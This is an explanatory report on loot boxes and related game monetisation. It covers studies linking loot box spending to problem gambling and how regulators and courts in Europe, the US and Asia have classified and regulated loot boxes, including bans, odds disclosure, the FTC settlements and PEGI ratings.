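A company can copy a digital item at almost no cost, so any scarcity is artificial. Companies usually create it by setting a deadline, so a player who waits may lose the chance to buy. Gacha players interviewed by Du and Wolfe said that talk about "must-have" limited characters made them afraid of missing out. One spent $30 after seeing other people's videos and drawings of a character. Interviewees in *It’s the Attraction of Winning That Draws You in*, a study of UK gamers, also named time-limited events as a prompt to buy.

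These accounts help explain why deadlines might work but cannot measure how much extra people spend. In *From isolated openings to streaks*, Borja-Block, Moreno Martín and colleagues (2026) observed players' behaviour in 13 livestreams. Of the 490 loot box openings they coded, 93% belonged to runs of two or more. Runs were more common when the screen showed a temporary offer or a balance of virtual currency. Once a run had started, rare prizes and near misses explained little about whether it continued, although rare items increased players' stated urge to continue in the *Overwatch* study.

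The streamers were performing for an audience, which gave them another reason to keep opening boxes. They may also have gone to the in-game shop, where offers and balances appear, because they already planned to open several boxes. The results are consistent with deadlines encouraging repeated purchases, but they are weak evidence that deadlines cause them. Limited-time items also did little to strengthen the link with gambling problems in the earlier survey of teenagers.

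Virtual currencies may raise spending by hiding an item's price and separating payment from purchase. If the company sells coins in bundles that do not match its prices, buyers are also left with coins they can use only if they buy more. The livestream study provides some evidence of an effect, but it has the same weakness.

Daily rewards give players a bonus for logging in. A streak makes the bonus grow with each consecutive day and resets it after a missed one, so a player loses more by skipping a day the longer the streak has run. Players buy a battle pass and then unlock its items by playing, so stopping early wastes some of the money they spent. Meschik and colleagues cite research in which players compared daily rewards to work but still tried to collect them every day. This suggests that a feature can bring people back without giving them much pleasure. The research does not show that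 streaks raise spending or cause lasting harm, and there is less evidence on streaks than on any of the other features.

### Trading cards

Physical trading cards let researchers study random purchases without a video game. Buyers of a *Magic: The Gathering* pack do not know which cards are inside, and a few cards are worth far more than the pack. If random contents alone explained the link between loot box spending and gambling problems, card spending should be linked to those problems just as strongly.

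Zendle, Walasek and colleagues surveyed 726 card players for *Links between problem gambling and spending on booster packs in collectible card games* (2021) and found almost no relationship between gambling severity and spending on packs. Severity accounted for 0.4% of the variation in spending in physical shops and 0.8% in online shops. Further tests ruled out a link that accounted for 4% or more of the variation, the level the researchers considered important in practice.

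A larger survey did find a link between spending on physical card packs and problem gambling. In *Card pack and loot box spending are both positively correlated with problem gambling*, Xiao, Zendle and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,961 card players. The correlation with problem gambling was 0.15 for spending on physical packs and 0.31 for spending on loot boxes. Neither kind of spending had a meaningful link with worse mental health.

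The two surveys conflict less than they seem to. A correlation of 0.15 accounts for about 2% of the variation, which is below the 4% that the first survey ruled out. The samples also differed. In the earlier survey, 90% of participants were men and most were in their twenties, while the later group was older and evenly split between men and women. In both surveys, the link for physical cards was much weaker than the one researchers usually find for loot boxes.

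The 2021 paper suggests some reasons. Players can buy and open thousands of dollars' worth of loot boxes in minutes, with lights and sounds to mark a good result, whereas buyers of physical cards have to get a pack and tear it open. They can also trade for the cards they need. But the later survey found a correlation of only 0.19 for virtual card packs, which are loot boxes in card-based video games. Players can open those quickly too, so speed is probably not the whole explanation.

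### When people pay with their time

Social media companies earn money from attention, so their users lose time to overuse. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) used a randomised experiment to estimate how much of their social media use people would rather avoid. In 2020, about 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

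The researchers offered randomly chosen participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. They still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less than the others in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. The effect outlasted the payments, which suggests that people use the apps out of habit rather than deciding afresh each day.

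In a second random draw, some participants got a tool for setting daily limits on each app. Most could not override a limit on the spot. Nobody paid them to use the tool, but 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept doing so until the final weeks. Average use in this group fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Someone who is content with their use has no reason to restrict it in advance, so the researchers treated this drop as a measure of self-control problems, meaning that people use the apps more than they would have chosen beforehand.

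The study is best known for its estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use, or 48 minutes a day. The experiment itself measured a reduction of 22 minutes, or 16%. The higher figure comes from a mathematical model that adds the effect of habit. Using an app less today weakens the urge to use it tomorrow, so the reduction grows over time. The model's estimate depends on assumptions about how quickly habits fade and how use responds to incentives.

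In *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) return to the experiment and stress how much people differ. They estimate from a model that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes to daily use for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. The benefits of cutting back were small. Wellbeing in the paid group rose by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because people could concentrate better, with no clear change in happiness, anxiety or depression. In a 2025 experiment, five more weeks without Facebook or Instagram improved a similar measure by about 0.05 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile to roughly the 52nd.

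The participants were volunteers recruited through advertisements, and the surveys guided them through setting their limits, so a tool hidden in a phone's settings would probably have a smaller effect. The experiment also took place before short videos became popular. It measured the apps as a whole, so it does not show how much of the overuse comes from endless scrolling, autoplaying videos or anything else.

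### Most players spend little

Most people who play these games are far from having such problems. In the Austrian survey, 58% of the pupils who played games with in-game purchases had bought nothing in the past year, and about 42% of those who did buy spent less than €50. Lundy, Raman and colleagues (2023) report in *Pay to (Not) Play* that only 3.5% of mobile players spend any money and that most of those pay $1 to $5 a month.

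Lundy and colleagues also explain how charging a high price to skip a wait could make players happier. In their model, people value an achievement because it takes effort. If anyone could skip the wait for a few cents, the achievement would mean little, so a high price can benefit the majority who never pay it. But the model assumes that players always choose what is best for them, which leaves out the self-control problems that Allcott and colleagues set out to measure.

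Ordinary players may get less out of a game if loot boxes disappear. When Amano and Simonov simulated a ban with no other changes to the puzzle game, these players got 25.4% less value from playing because they lost the characters that help them progress. A company could soften the loss by selling the characters directly or making the stages easier. In the simulations, a cap on spending preserved most of the help that players got from the boxes.

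People can also overuse something that is good for them on the whole. Allcott and colleagues estimate that social media overuse costs people in the United States about $20 billion a year, and cite estimates that individual platforms are worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion to their users. They also cite a study by Bursztyn and colleagues that found a net loss after counting the costs to people who stay off the platforms. Some people keep using a platform they wish didn't exist because they would be cut off from everyone else if only they left.

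The typical player probably enjoys these features at little cost. But companies earn very little from the typical player, and their revenue depends on a group of players who more often have problems.

### How much depends on randomness

Randomness seems to matter for gambling problems. Zendle and Cairns found that these problems were more strongly linked to buying loot boxes than to other purchases, though the difference was less clear in their second survey. The results for trading cards suggest that randomness matters most when combined with other features of video games.

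The evidence suggests that loss of control over gaming or spending is related to monetisation more broadly. Among the 199 adults in *Associations between alcohol consumption and spending on gambling like mechanisms*, loot box spending correlated at 0.41 with symptoms of excessive gaming but only 0.22 with problem gambling. In the Austrian survey, pupils' total spending correlated at 0.26 with symptoms of gaming disorder, but the survey did not ask what they had bought, so loot boxes could account for part of that result. Meschik and colleagues cite a 2020 study of *Fortnite* in which players' spending was related to their friends' purchases but not to symptoms of gaming disorder.

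People can lose control of their social media use without buying anything, but this does not show whether the harm depends on random rewards, because users never know whether the next post will be good. A better test, which none of these studies ran, would randomly assign players to be offered the same items either in loot boxes or as direct purchases, and track their spending over months.

Some companies have dropped loot boxes but kept other ways to encourage spending. According to Meschik and colleagues, *Brawl Stars* and *Overwatch 2* no longer sell loot boxes but still use other dark patterns, which are designs that push people into choices they would not otherwise make.

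## How have regulators decided whether a loot box is gambling?

Regulators have mostly dealt with loot boxes separately from the other ways games encourage spending, because random rewards might fall under existing gambling laws. In most countries, a company needs a licence to offer gambling and may not offer it to children. If loot boxes are gambling, these laws already prohibit selling them in games that teenagers play.

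Gambling laws differ between countries, and the EU leaves them to its member states. The German parliament's research service, Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestags (2024), therefore had to examine eleven other European countries separately when it compared the rules on loot boxes.

### Stake, chance and prize

Under the usual test, an activity is gambling if the player pays or risks something (the stake), chance affects the outcome, and the player may win a prize of value. A game company therefore needs to remove only one of these elements to avoid meeting the test. Frankfurt Kurnit's *New York and Washington Take On the Final Boss of Loot Boxes*, an article by an American law firm, stresses that this is how the industry's lawyers read the statutes and that it is not settled law.

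Chance is the hardest part to remove from a loot box, because without it the box is a direct purchase. Valve, the maker of *Counter-Strike*, has come close to removing it in Germany. According to PC Gamer's *Valve asks New York court to dismiss Counter-Strike lawsuit*, the company had to add an item that lets players see what is in a case before they open it. But players have to buy what they see before they can look into another case, so they still don't know what the next one will contain.

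Companies have more room to dispute the stake when players use in-game currency. A player who makes a Wish in *Genshin Impact*, for example, spends Primogems, not dollars. Frankfurt Kurnit explains that if the currency has no value outside the game, a company can argue that the player has staked nothing.

In 2018, Belgium's Gaming Commission rejected the argument that opening a loot box with in-game coins involves no wager, because Belgian law covers a wager of any kind and players had paid real money for the coins. Casino gamblers also exchange cash for chips before they bet. The argument is stronger for coins that players earn by playing, and the Belgian finding concerned only paid boxes.

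### Items that players cannot sell

The Belgian finding came from the commission's secretariat. Its *Research Report on Loot Boxes* (Naessens, 2018) examined *Overwatch*, *Star Wars Battlefront II*, *Counter-Strike: Global Offensive* and *FIFA 18*. Belgian law defines gambling by four elements: a game, a wager, the possibility of winning or losing, and chance. The paid boxes met all four in every game except *Battlefront II*, where Electronic Arts (EA) had already stopped selling them.

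In *Overwatch*, players could win only decorations and similar extras tied to their account. Naessens considered these enough to count as a prize because players valued them and the company promoted them as valuable. Companies that kept selling paid loot boxes in Belgium risked prosecution. EA stopped selling *FIFA*'s virtual currency there in January 2019, but *Loot boxes remain prevalent in Belgium despite their “ban”* reports that other companies' loot boxes stayed common.

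The Dutch regulator gave a different answer in the same month. The Netherlands Gaming Authority's *Study into loot boxes* (2018) examined ten games. Chance decided the contents of the boxes in all ten, but the authority found only four unlawful, because players of those four could trade their prizes, which gave the prizes a market value. In Belgium, even a decoration that players could not sell counted as a prize. The Dutch authority also advised publishers to remove features that might encourage addiction, such as near-win effects and the option to open boxes in quick succession. The law firm CMS reported that publishers had until 20 June 2018 to comply.

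The UK also requires a prize that people can turn into money, since the Gambling Act 2005 defines a prize as "money or money's worth". *Government response to the call for evidence on loot boxes* (2022) concluded a review that began in 2020, and ministers left the Act unchanged. In an answer reproduced on Parallel Parliament, a website of parliamentary records, a minister explained that most loot boxes are unlikely to meet the definition because players can usually use their rewards only within the game and cannot sell them for real currency. The Gambling Commission, Britain's regulator, decides case by case whether to act against a particular game.

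The same minister accepted that buying loot boxes was associated with problem gambling but said that research had not established a causal link. That evidence was relevant to whether Parliament should change the Act, but not to whether loot boxes already counted as gambling, because the Act's definition does not mention harm. The Act can therefore cover a village raffle with a small cash prize but exclude a product that seriously harms many people.

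Requiring a cash value gives companies and courts a fairly clear test, but the test does not match the evidence on harm. In the 2019 survey of teenagers, the link between loot boxes and gambling problems was not clearly different when players could sell what they won. A company can avoid the British definition by tying every item to the account that won it, but players may find the boxes just as hard to stop opening.

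A US federal appeals court took a third view in *Kater v. Churchill Downs* (2018), a case about a free casino app whose chips players could not officially exchange for cash. The court held that the chips were still a "thing of value" under Washington State law, because players needed them to keep playing and had to buy more when they ran out. That reasoning might extend to a loot box character that helps a player get further in a game, but it would be harder to apply to a decoration.

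### Items with an outside market

It is much easier to argue that an item is a prize of value once players can sell it, but they may sell it on a website that the game company neither runs nor permits. EA forbids players to sell *FIFA* coins for money, and some do it anyway. In 2017 Britain's Gambling Commission brought no case against EA but prosecuted two men behind FutGalaxy, an outside website where people, including children, bet with *FIFA* currency.

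An Austrian court instead held the seller responsible. According to Lewis Silkin's *Out of the box thinking*, the court ordered Sony, which sells *FIFA* packs through its PlayStation shop, to refund €338.26. The court found that the packs were illegal gambling because players could resell the random items for a profit, which gave the items a financial value.

An appeal court in Vienna also decided for players in 2023. DLA Piper's *Game Changer Austrias Evolving Stance on Loot Boxes* (2024) notes that the decision implied a right to reclaim money spent on packs and encouraged many others to sue. The sums claimed grew, and one player's claim for €10,057.69 reached Austria's Supreme Court in Oberster Gerichtshof's *TE OGH 2026/3/10 1Ob9/26v* (2026).

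The question is sharper for *Counter-Strike* because Valve itself runs a market for the items. On 25 February 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sued Valve in state court. She called its loot boxes "quintessential gambling" (Insurance Journal, 2026). The state accuses Valve of using gambling to make money from games that have been free to play for years, according to CBS News' *New York AG Letitia James sues video game giant Valve*.

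New York relies on its constitution's ban on gambling and two sections of its criminal law. It argues that the $2.49 a player pays for the key to a case is the stake. The prize is a skin, a decoration for a weapon, and it has value because Valve lets players transfer and sell skins. The state is asking for three times the profit Valve made from the boxes and an end to their sale in New York.

In May 2026 Valve asked Judge Nancy Bannon to dismiss the lawsuit. Its lawyers argue that a buyer risks nothing, because every case contains one skin and the player "always receives exactly what he paid for". In *You've Probably Opened One Without Thinking*, Elmarhar (2026) imagines a player who spends a few dollars and gets a skin worth 12 cents. Valve would call that a completed sale, while New York would call it a lost bet. Valve's argument seems too broad, because it would also exempt a casino that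 gave every losing player an item of trivial value.

Valve also argues that skins are not "something of value" as New York's gambling law defines it, because they are not money, property, or tokens that people can exchange for either. This argument is hard to reconcile with a market where some skins sell for thousands of dollars. Players who sell skins through Valve receive credit for its store, but they can sell them for cash on other websites.

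The comparison with baseball cards is a better argument. People buy sealed packs hoping for a rare card, and the best cards sell for large sums (one went for $5.2 million). Valve's lawyers say no legislature or court has ever treated this as illegal gambling. If New York's reading of the law is right, sellers of card packs and mystery toys might be committing a crime too.

Frankfurt Kurnit points out that the law on cards is less settled than this implies. Buyers sued several card makers in the 1990s and 2000s, but judges dismissed the cases because the buyers had received the cards they paid for and could not show a loss. The judges never decided whether a card pack is gambling. Someone who buys a card owns it, whereas players only have a licence to use a skin.

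In August 2026, Elmarhar described New York's case as ongoing and also counted two class actions against Valve in Washington State, brought by players rather than the state. In one of them, *Flauto v. Valve*, which began in federal court on 9 March 2026, the players rely on a Washington law that lets people recover money lost in illegal gambling. They also claim that Valve broke the state's consumer protection law and unjustly enriched itself. Frankfurt Kurnit explains that they may face the same obstacle as the card buyers if Valve can persuade the court that a player who gets an unwanted skin has still received something for the money.

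### A pack inside a game of skill

The best-known European cases concern Ultimate Team, a *FIFA* mode in which players assemble a squad of footballers and use it in online matches. CMS's *Dutch court rules FIFA loot boxes not a game of chance* explains that everyone begins with a starter kit. Packs contain a random selection of more footballers. Players need no skill to open a pack, but they do need skill to win matches with the footballers they get from it.

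In 2019 the Dutch regulator, now called the Netherlands Gambling Authority in English, ordered EA to remove the packs. If EA failed to comply, it would owe €250,000 for each week of delay, according to AKD's *Loot boxes are legal in the Netherlands* (2022), up to €5 million for each of two EA companies. News reports often called this a €10 million fine, although EA would owe nothing if it obeyed. The District Court of The Hague upheld the order in 2020, reasoning that the packs were a game of chance in themselves because people could open them separately from the matches.

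On 9 March 2022 the Council of State, the highest Dutch administrative court, overturned the penalty. As *Paid video game loot boxes are not gambling* explains, the judges held that the packs could not be assessed as a separate game. Players got and opened them in Ultimate Team and mostly used the contents in matches. The regulator had pointed out that some people could open packs and trade the contents without playing, but had not shown that this happened on a large scale.

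The judges then considered Ultimate Team as a whole and found it to be a game of skill to which the packs add some chance. Bird & Bird's *FIFA 22 loot boxes no longer regarded as gambling in the Netherlands* describes the decision as a set of steps for assessing any loot box. Under those steps, a box that many people open for its own sake, or one in a game that is mostly luck, could still need a licence.

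The result depends on whether opening a pack is a separate game or part of a larger one. A raffle at a chess tournament is still a raffle, however well the contestants play, but shuffling the cards is part of bridge. The judges thought packs were more like the shuffle. This reasoning fits players who buy a few packs to improve their team better than it fits someone who opens hundreds in an evening and hardly plays. In the puzzle game that Amano and Simonov studied, the boxes' usefulness in play explained little of the value that heavy spenders got from them.

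In response to the ruling, members of six Dutch parties proposed a motion on 30 June 2022 for stricter regulation and possibly a complete ban, according to Clifford Chance's *The ultimate loot drop* (2022). On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, a set of consumer rules for the whole EU that is not yet law.

Austria's Supreme Court reached a similar result on 18 December 2025, when it held that *FIFA* packs are not games of chance under Austrian law and dismissed the player's claim. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court Shifts the Playing Field* (2026) explains that the judges considered the gameplay as a whole instead of the packs in isolation. Lower courts had disagreed about which approach to take, and the Higher Regional Court of Vienna had already ruled against this player. Players' earlier victories are therefore no longer a reliable guide to Austrian law,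 at least for *FIFA*.

The Austrian addiction service Fachstelle Glücksspielsucht criticised the judgment in its *Stellungnahme zum OGH-Urteil 6 Ob 228/24h*. It argues that research links loot boxes to excessive spending and addictive behaviour, and that they lead people into traditional gambling. The follow-up studies cannot establish the last point. Even strong evidence of harm would be a better argument for changing the law than for saying the judges misread it, because Austrian law defines gambling by how far chance decides a game's outcome.

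Countries also differ in how much a game must depend on chance to count as gambling. Austria requires chance to decide the outcome entirely or mostly, while in Belgium a minor element of chance is enough. British law treats a game that mixes chance and skill as a game of chance, so the skill in *FIFA* would not protect EA there. Its packs fall outside the Gambling Act only if the prizes are not worth money. The same product is therefore gambling in Belgium but lawful in the Netherlands and the UK for unrelated reasons.

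### The move to consumer law

A Canadian case shows why lawyers began to look beyond gambling law. In *Sutherland v. Electronic Arts*, a player in British Columbia tried to bring a class action over loot boxes in EA's games, claiming that they were illegal gambling and that EA had sold them deceptively. In March 2023 the province's Supreme Court rejected the gambling claim because players had no prospect of winning or losing anything with real-world value. The judge allowed the deceptive practices claim to go ahead under British Columbia's consumer protection law.

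US regulators have also moved from gambling law towards consumer protection law. *How Does US Consumer Protection Law Apply to Video Game Loot Boxes* (Hoppe, 2026) explains that under laws against unfair or deceptive practices, nobody has to prove that a digital reward is a "thing of value". Regulators can look instead at hidden odds, confusing currencies and purchases by children. Petschinka and Terharen (2026) likewise turn from gambling law to dark patterns in discussing Austria after the *FIFA* ruling.

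The main federal consumer protection law in the United States bans deceptive and unfair practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces this law and a separate children's privacy law, which requires companies to get a parent's consent before collecting personal data from a child under 13.

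In December 2022 Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, agreed to pay $520 million in the FTC's largest game settlement, which did not depend on loot boxes. The FTC alleged that a confusing button layout caused players to buy things by accident, for instance while trying to wake the game from sleep mode or look at an item more closely. Until 2018 Epic had also let children buy virtual currency with a saved card without asking the cardholder. Epic locked the accounts of customers who disputed charges with their card company, so they lost access to everything they had bought.

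$245 million of the total was for refunds. The order on purchases forbids Epic from charging people through dark patterns or without their clear consent, and from locking them out for disputing a charge. The other $275 million was a penalty under the children's privacy law. The FTC alleged that Epic had collected young children's data without their parents' consent and had harmed children and teenagers by putting them in voice and text chat with strangers. Epic had to turn off such chat by default for both groups. Most of the purchases in the case were direct, so a gambling regulator could not have acted on them.

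In January 2025 HoYoverse, the publisher of *Genshin Impact*, agreed to pay $20 million to settle an FTC case over loot boxes. The FTC alleged that the company had misled players about the real cost of featured characters and the odds of winning them, and had unfairly marketed loot boxes to children and teenagers. It also alleged that HoYoverse had collected young children's data without their parents' consent.

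Under the settlement, HoYoverse may not sell loot boxes to anyone under 16 without a parent's consent. It must disclose the odds and the exchange rates between its currencies. It must also let players buy boxes directly with real money, so that they can see a price in dollars, and delete data it collected from children under 13 unless a parent consents to the company keeping it. HoYoverse settled while disputing many of the allegations.

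The payment was small, at most half of one percent of the game's more than $4 billion in sales. The other terms probably matter more, but they bind only one company. Both cases ended in settlements, so no court decided whether the FTC's theories were right, and other publishers can argue that their own designs are different. The FTC's view of what is unfair may also change. Ferguson, who rejected the argument about confusing currencies, became the agency's chairman a few days after the settlement.

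Consumers who sue for themselves may have to show that the company misled them. In 2022 a federal court in Washington State rejected a claim by parents whose children had bought Valve's loot boxes (Winston & Strawn, *Loot Box Update*, 2022). The parents argued that the boxes were online gambling and that Valve had failed to disclose this. But they had never used Valve's store or read anything the company had published about the boxes, so they could not show that the failure to disclose had caused their loss. An arbitrator had already decided that the children had no such claim themselves.

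Gambling law is more powerful where it applies, because it can stop a company from selling loot boxes to children, or from selling them at all without a licence, even if the company is honest about the odds. But in most countries it applies only when there is a prize of value, so companies can avoid it by preventing resale. It also does not cover deadlines, daily rewards, battle passes or direct purchases, however much people overspend on them.

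Consumer law can cover all of these features, whether or not they involve chance, but only if someone can show deception or unfairness. Children are the easiest group to protect this way because they are less able to understand or avoid the cost. An adult who knows the odds, sees the price in dollars and still spends more than they can afford has a much weaker case. Lawmakers could protect that adult with a specific rule like Brazil's ban on loot boxes in games for children and teenagers, but the rule would have to cover adults too.

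## Did the bans, disclosure rules and age ratings work?

Companies have mostly followed loot box rules when the law required them to and a regulator checked, and have often ignored them otherwise. Researchers know much less about whether the rules reduce spending or harm, because most studies have looked at what games display rather than what players do.

### Belgium's ban

In *Breaking Ban*, Xiao checked whether companies had obeyed Belgium's 2018 ban by examining the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games on the Belgian App Store in mid-2022. Xiao and Park describe the method in *Better than industry self-regulation* (2025). A researcher plays each game for up to an hour, stopping at the first random item that costs real money or a currency bought with real money. This method misses loot boxes that appear only later in a game, so it tends to undercount the games that contain them.

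Of the 100 games in the Belgian sample, 82 still sold loot boxes despite the ban. Among games rated suitable for minors, the share was between 54% and 80%, depending on the age rating. The 82 include games that imitate slot machines or poker without paying out money, which the Gaming Commission confirmed to Xiao are also gambling under Belgian law. Loot boxes were about as common in Belgium as in the UK and the Netherlands, which had no ban.

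The ban failed mainly because nobody enforced it. *Non-compliance with and non-enforcement of UK loot box industry self-regulation* (Xiao and Lund) explains that the commission had the money and staff to supervise casinos and bookmakers, but the games industry consists of many smaller companies, often based abroad. *The Belgian ‘ban’ on loot boxes did NOT work* (Xiao, 2023) reports that Belgium's justice minister accepted the audit's results.

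Companies that tried to comply also struggled to block access to loot boxes in Belgium. One poker game seems to have blocked players by IP address, but the block failed at Brussels Airport. Xiao could also reach loot boxes in UK versions of games while in Belgium.

The ban still had some effect. MCV's *Belgium isn’t enforcing loot box ban, claims research study* lists Nintendo, EA, Valve and Psyonix as companies that stopped selling loot boxes there. Theriault (2026), in *Some Pokemon And Nintendo Mobile Games Have Age Rating Raised In Europe*, adds that *Pokémon Masters EX* and *Pokémon TCG Pocket* never came out in Belgium. An audit of the games on sale cannot count the ones that left, so the 82% figure understates the ban's effect. Players who lost those games may have moved to others that still sold loot boxes, which would have shifted customers to companies that ignored the law, but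 nobody has measured whether this happened.

*Loot boxes remain prevalent in Belgium despite their “ban”* includes the published peer review of the audit, in which the editor, Veli-Matti Karhulahti, warned against calling the ban ineffective so soon. For comparison, Finland has required cyclists to wear helmets since 2003 without fining anyone, and helmet use has risen from 35% to 60%. The comparison is limited because helmets protect the cyclists who wear them, while companies lose income by removing loot boxes.

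### Published odds in South Korea and China

A milder rule lets companies sell loot boxes but makes them publish the odds. South Korea's games industry adopted this rule voluntarily in 2017. The industry's own monitoring body reported compliance above 90% and published a monthly list of offenders, but Valve's *Dota 2* stayed on the list for more than five years. In January 2024 the consumer regulator fined Nexon, one of the country's largest game companies, ₩11.6 billion (about $8.9 million) for publishing false odds in *Maple Story*. Publishing the odds became a legal requirement on 22 March 2024.

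Xiao and Park took the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in South Korea on that day and checked them over the following weeks. Ninety had loot boxes, and 76 of those (84.4%) published the odds. The researchers compared this rate with the results of earlier studies that used almost the same method.

| Country and date | Basis of the rule | Games with loot boxes that published odds |
|---|---|---|
| Mainland China, 2020 | Specific law | 95.6% |
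| Mainland China, early 2024 | Specific law | 96.9% |
| South Korea, early 2024 | Specific law | 84.4% |
| UK, 2021 | Industry self-regulation | 64.0% |
| Netherlands, mid-2024 | General consumer law, not enforced against game companies | 34.9% |

The pattern favours legislation, but it comes from comparing countries. Nobody used this method in South Korea before the law took effect, so the study cannot show how much the law improved compliance. The industry had earlier reported compliance of over 90%, which would suggest a decline if accurate. Xiao and Park doubt that figure, partly because the industry was monitoring itself and may have checked only the most obvious loot boxes.

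Their own study also has the second weakness, because they checked only the first loot box they found in each game. More thorough studies in China and the UK found that games that gave odds for their main loot boxes often gave none for others.

Many of the published odds were also hard to find or use. Only 54 of the 90 games gave the chance of winning each individual item, as the law requires. In 31 games, the odds appeared on the purchase screen or behind a button that mentioned probabilities, and just two games showed them without a tap. In *EA Sports FC Mobile*, the button led to an error page. One baseball game told players to leave the shop and look in the account settings.

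South Korea's game rating committee checks compliance by regularly monitoring the 100 most popular and highest-grossing games on various platforms and following up complaints from players. In the first 100 days it looked at 1,255 cases and asked for 266 corrections, of which companies made 185. The culture ministry issued formal orders in five of the other 81 cases, all against foreign companies, and none had complied by early July 2024. Ignoring an order can lead to two years in prison or a fine of up to ₩20 million (about $14,500), which is trivial for a large publisher. The committee can also ask Apple and Google to remove a game, but players would then lose everything they had bought in it.

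About half of the complaints alleged that published odds were false. An outsider can see whether a game displays odds but cannot easily tell whether those odds are true. In the Nexon case, investigators relied on internal company documents.

### Whether knowing the odds changes spending

The best available evidence on spending is a survey of Chinese players, which Xiao and Park summarise. Among players who had seen loot box odds, about 20% said they spent less as a result, about 10% said they spent more, and most reported no change. The survey relied on players' own accounts and had no comparison group. The effect on total spending is also unclear, because a few heavy spenders buying more could offset many light spenders buying less.

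Nobody tested the disclosure rule in an experiment before governments adopted it, and no published study has examined whether players understand the figures. Someone who reads the odds still has to work out how many boxes they are likely to need. Odds for a whole rarity class are even less useful to a player who wants one particular item. The Chinese players did appreciate the openness, and publishing odds lets regulators catch companies that lie, but it looks like a weak way to reduce spending.

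### Self-regulation in the UK

In July 2022 the UK government decided to let the industry try to solve the problem before considering a law. The trade body Ukie published 11 principles a year later and gave companies until 18 July 2024 to adopt them. Xiao and Lund tested three of the principles: anyone under 18 should need a parent's consent to buy a loot box, people should learn that a game contains loot boxes before they download it, and games should disclose the odds for every box.

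The researchers examined the UK's 100 highest-grossing iPhone games twice, using one list from January 2024 and another from the day of the deadline. They played each game for an hour, claimed to be 17 when asked their age, and tried to buy loot boxes or the currency for them. None of the games with loot boxes asked for a parent's consent. Only 23.5% disclosed that they contained loot boxes, and those disclosures were all hard to find. Only 8.6% gave odds for every loot box the researchers found.

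The figure was 64% in 2021, but the drop to 8.6% does not mean that compliance collapsed, because the earlier study covered one box per game and this one covered every box that could be found. The gap suggests that a quick check can miss a lot, and the South Korean figure might also be lower if the games were inspected more closely.

In June 2024 the researchers sent Apple and Ukie evidence from the first round. Months later, all the games that had been breaking the rules were still breaking them. Ukie has no power to enforce its principles. Apple, which has required games to publish odds since at least 2019, could have removed the games from its store but did not.

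The study's finding on parental consent does not account for Ask to Buy, an Apple setting that makes a child request a parent's approval for every purchase. A parent who turns it on can stop a child from buying virtual currency. But the request shows only that the child wants to buy the currency, such as green gems, and the parent gets no second request when the child spends it on loot boxes.

In *Self regulation by gaming companies for the use of loot boxes*, Dienes (2025) recommended the study after peer review and described compliance as minimal or non-existent. The reviewer thought the evidence justified the conclusions but asked for calmer wording than phrases such as "compliance is abysmal".

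### The UK government's own findings

The government commissioned separate research on the principles and published it on 4 December 2026. Xiao was a paid consultant on this research, so it is not wholly independent of the App Store study. The contractor, PUBLIC, worked with the University of York between September 2024 and April 2025. The team surveyed 2,331 parents through a research panel and 2,493 children aged 11 to 17 through schools.

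DCMS's *Government steps up industry pressure on loot box protections* (2026), an announcement by the UK ministry responsible for games, reported that 45% of children had spent money on loot boxes, but the true share is probably lower. Indie Tooling's *UK tells games industry to tighten loot box protections for kids* (2026) explains that the 45% covers children who had paid for loot boxes, random rewards or premium currency in the past year. A child who bought coins and spent them all on a chosen outfit would count. The researchers also used schools they could reach rather than a random selection. The gambling regulator found a share of 24% among 11–16-year-olds in 2022, but the two figures probably measure different things.

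The findings on parents are more useful for judging the principles. About 84% knew that some form of adult approval was available, so the industry had succeeded in publicising its controls. But a third lacked a basic understanding of loot boxes, which left them little reason to use controls that block them, and few knew about the risks. PUBLIC's *Lootboxes* (2026) also found that far fewer parents said their children bought loot boxes or related items than children said they bought them.

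The researchers also played 20 popular games for two hours each and found paid loot boxes in 13, including eight mobile games. Two of the eight gave odds for every box, and five had no way to ask for a refund within the game. Apple's store listings included a warning about paid random items for four of the eight, and Google's did for six. The sample is too small for precise estimates, but the results are consistent with the larger App Store study.

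Ministers had the results for almost a year before publishing them. According to Parallel Parliament, a minister told the House of Lords in January 2026 that the final report had arrived in December.

The government responded with a four-point plan instead of a law. The plan calls for better age checks, more awareness of the risks, clearer information about what players are buying, and a duty on the industry to monitor and report its progress. The aim is that no child can get a paid loot box without permission from a parent who understands the risks.

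Ukie agreed to lead the work. Its chief executive, Nick Poole, said that the industry shared the government's objective and that parental controls, spending limits and age ratings were already helping parents make informed choices. The research only partly supports this, since many parents knew about the controls but not about loot boxes.

*UK Loot Box Plan* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that the industry's detailed plan is due in late January 2027 and that the government will consider legislation if progress is too slow. The previous government also said in 2022 that it "will not hesitate to consider legislative options". The new plan again relies on a trade body that cannot punish its members. Regular reporting would at least reveal failure sooner, provided someone other than the industry checks the figures.

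### Higher age ratings in Europe

Since June 2026, PEGI, which rates games in the UK and much of Europe, has given a rating of 16 to newly submitted games that sell random items, including through loot boxes. Previously, more than 90% of mobile games with loot boxes were rated as suitable for 12-year-olds, according to Xiao and Park.

In October 2026 PEGI also started raising the ratings of digital-only games already on sale, Steininger (2026) reported in *Paid Random Items*. *Pokémon Go* moved up to 16, according to VGC's *EA Sports FC and Pokémon Go age ratings bumped to 16* (2026). Kicevski (2026), in *EA Sports FC 27 Gets PEGI 16*, points out that *EA Sports FC 27* is rated 16 while *FC 25*, which also sells random packs, is still rated 3. This is probably because *FC 25* was also sold on disc, so the October revision did not cover it.

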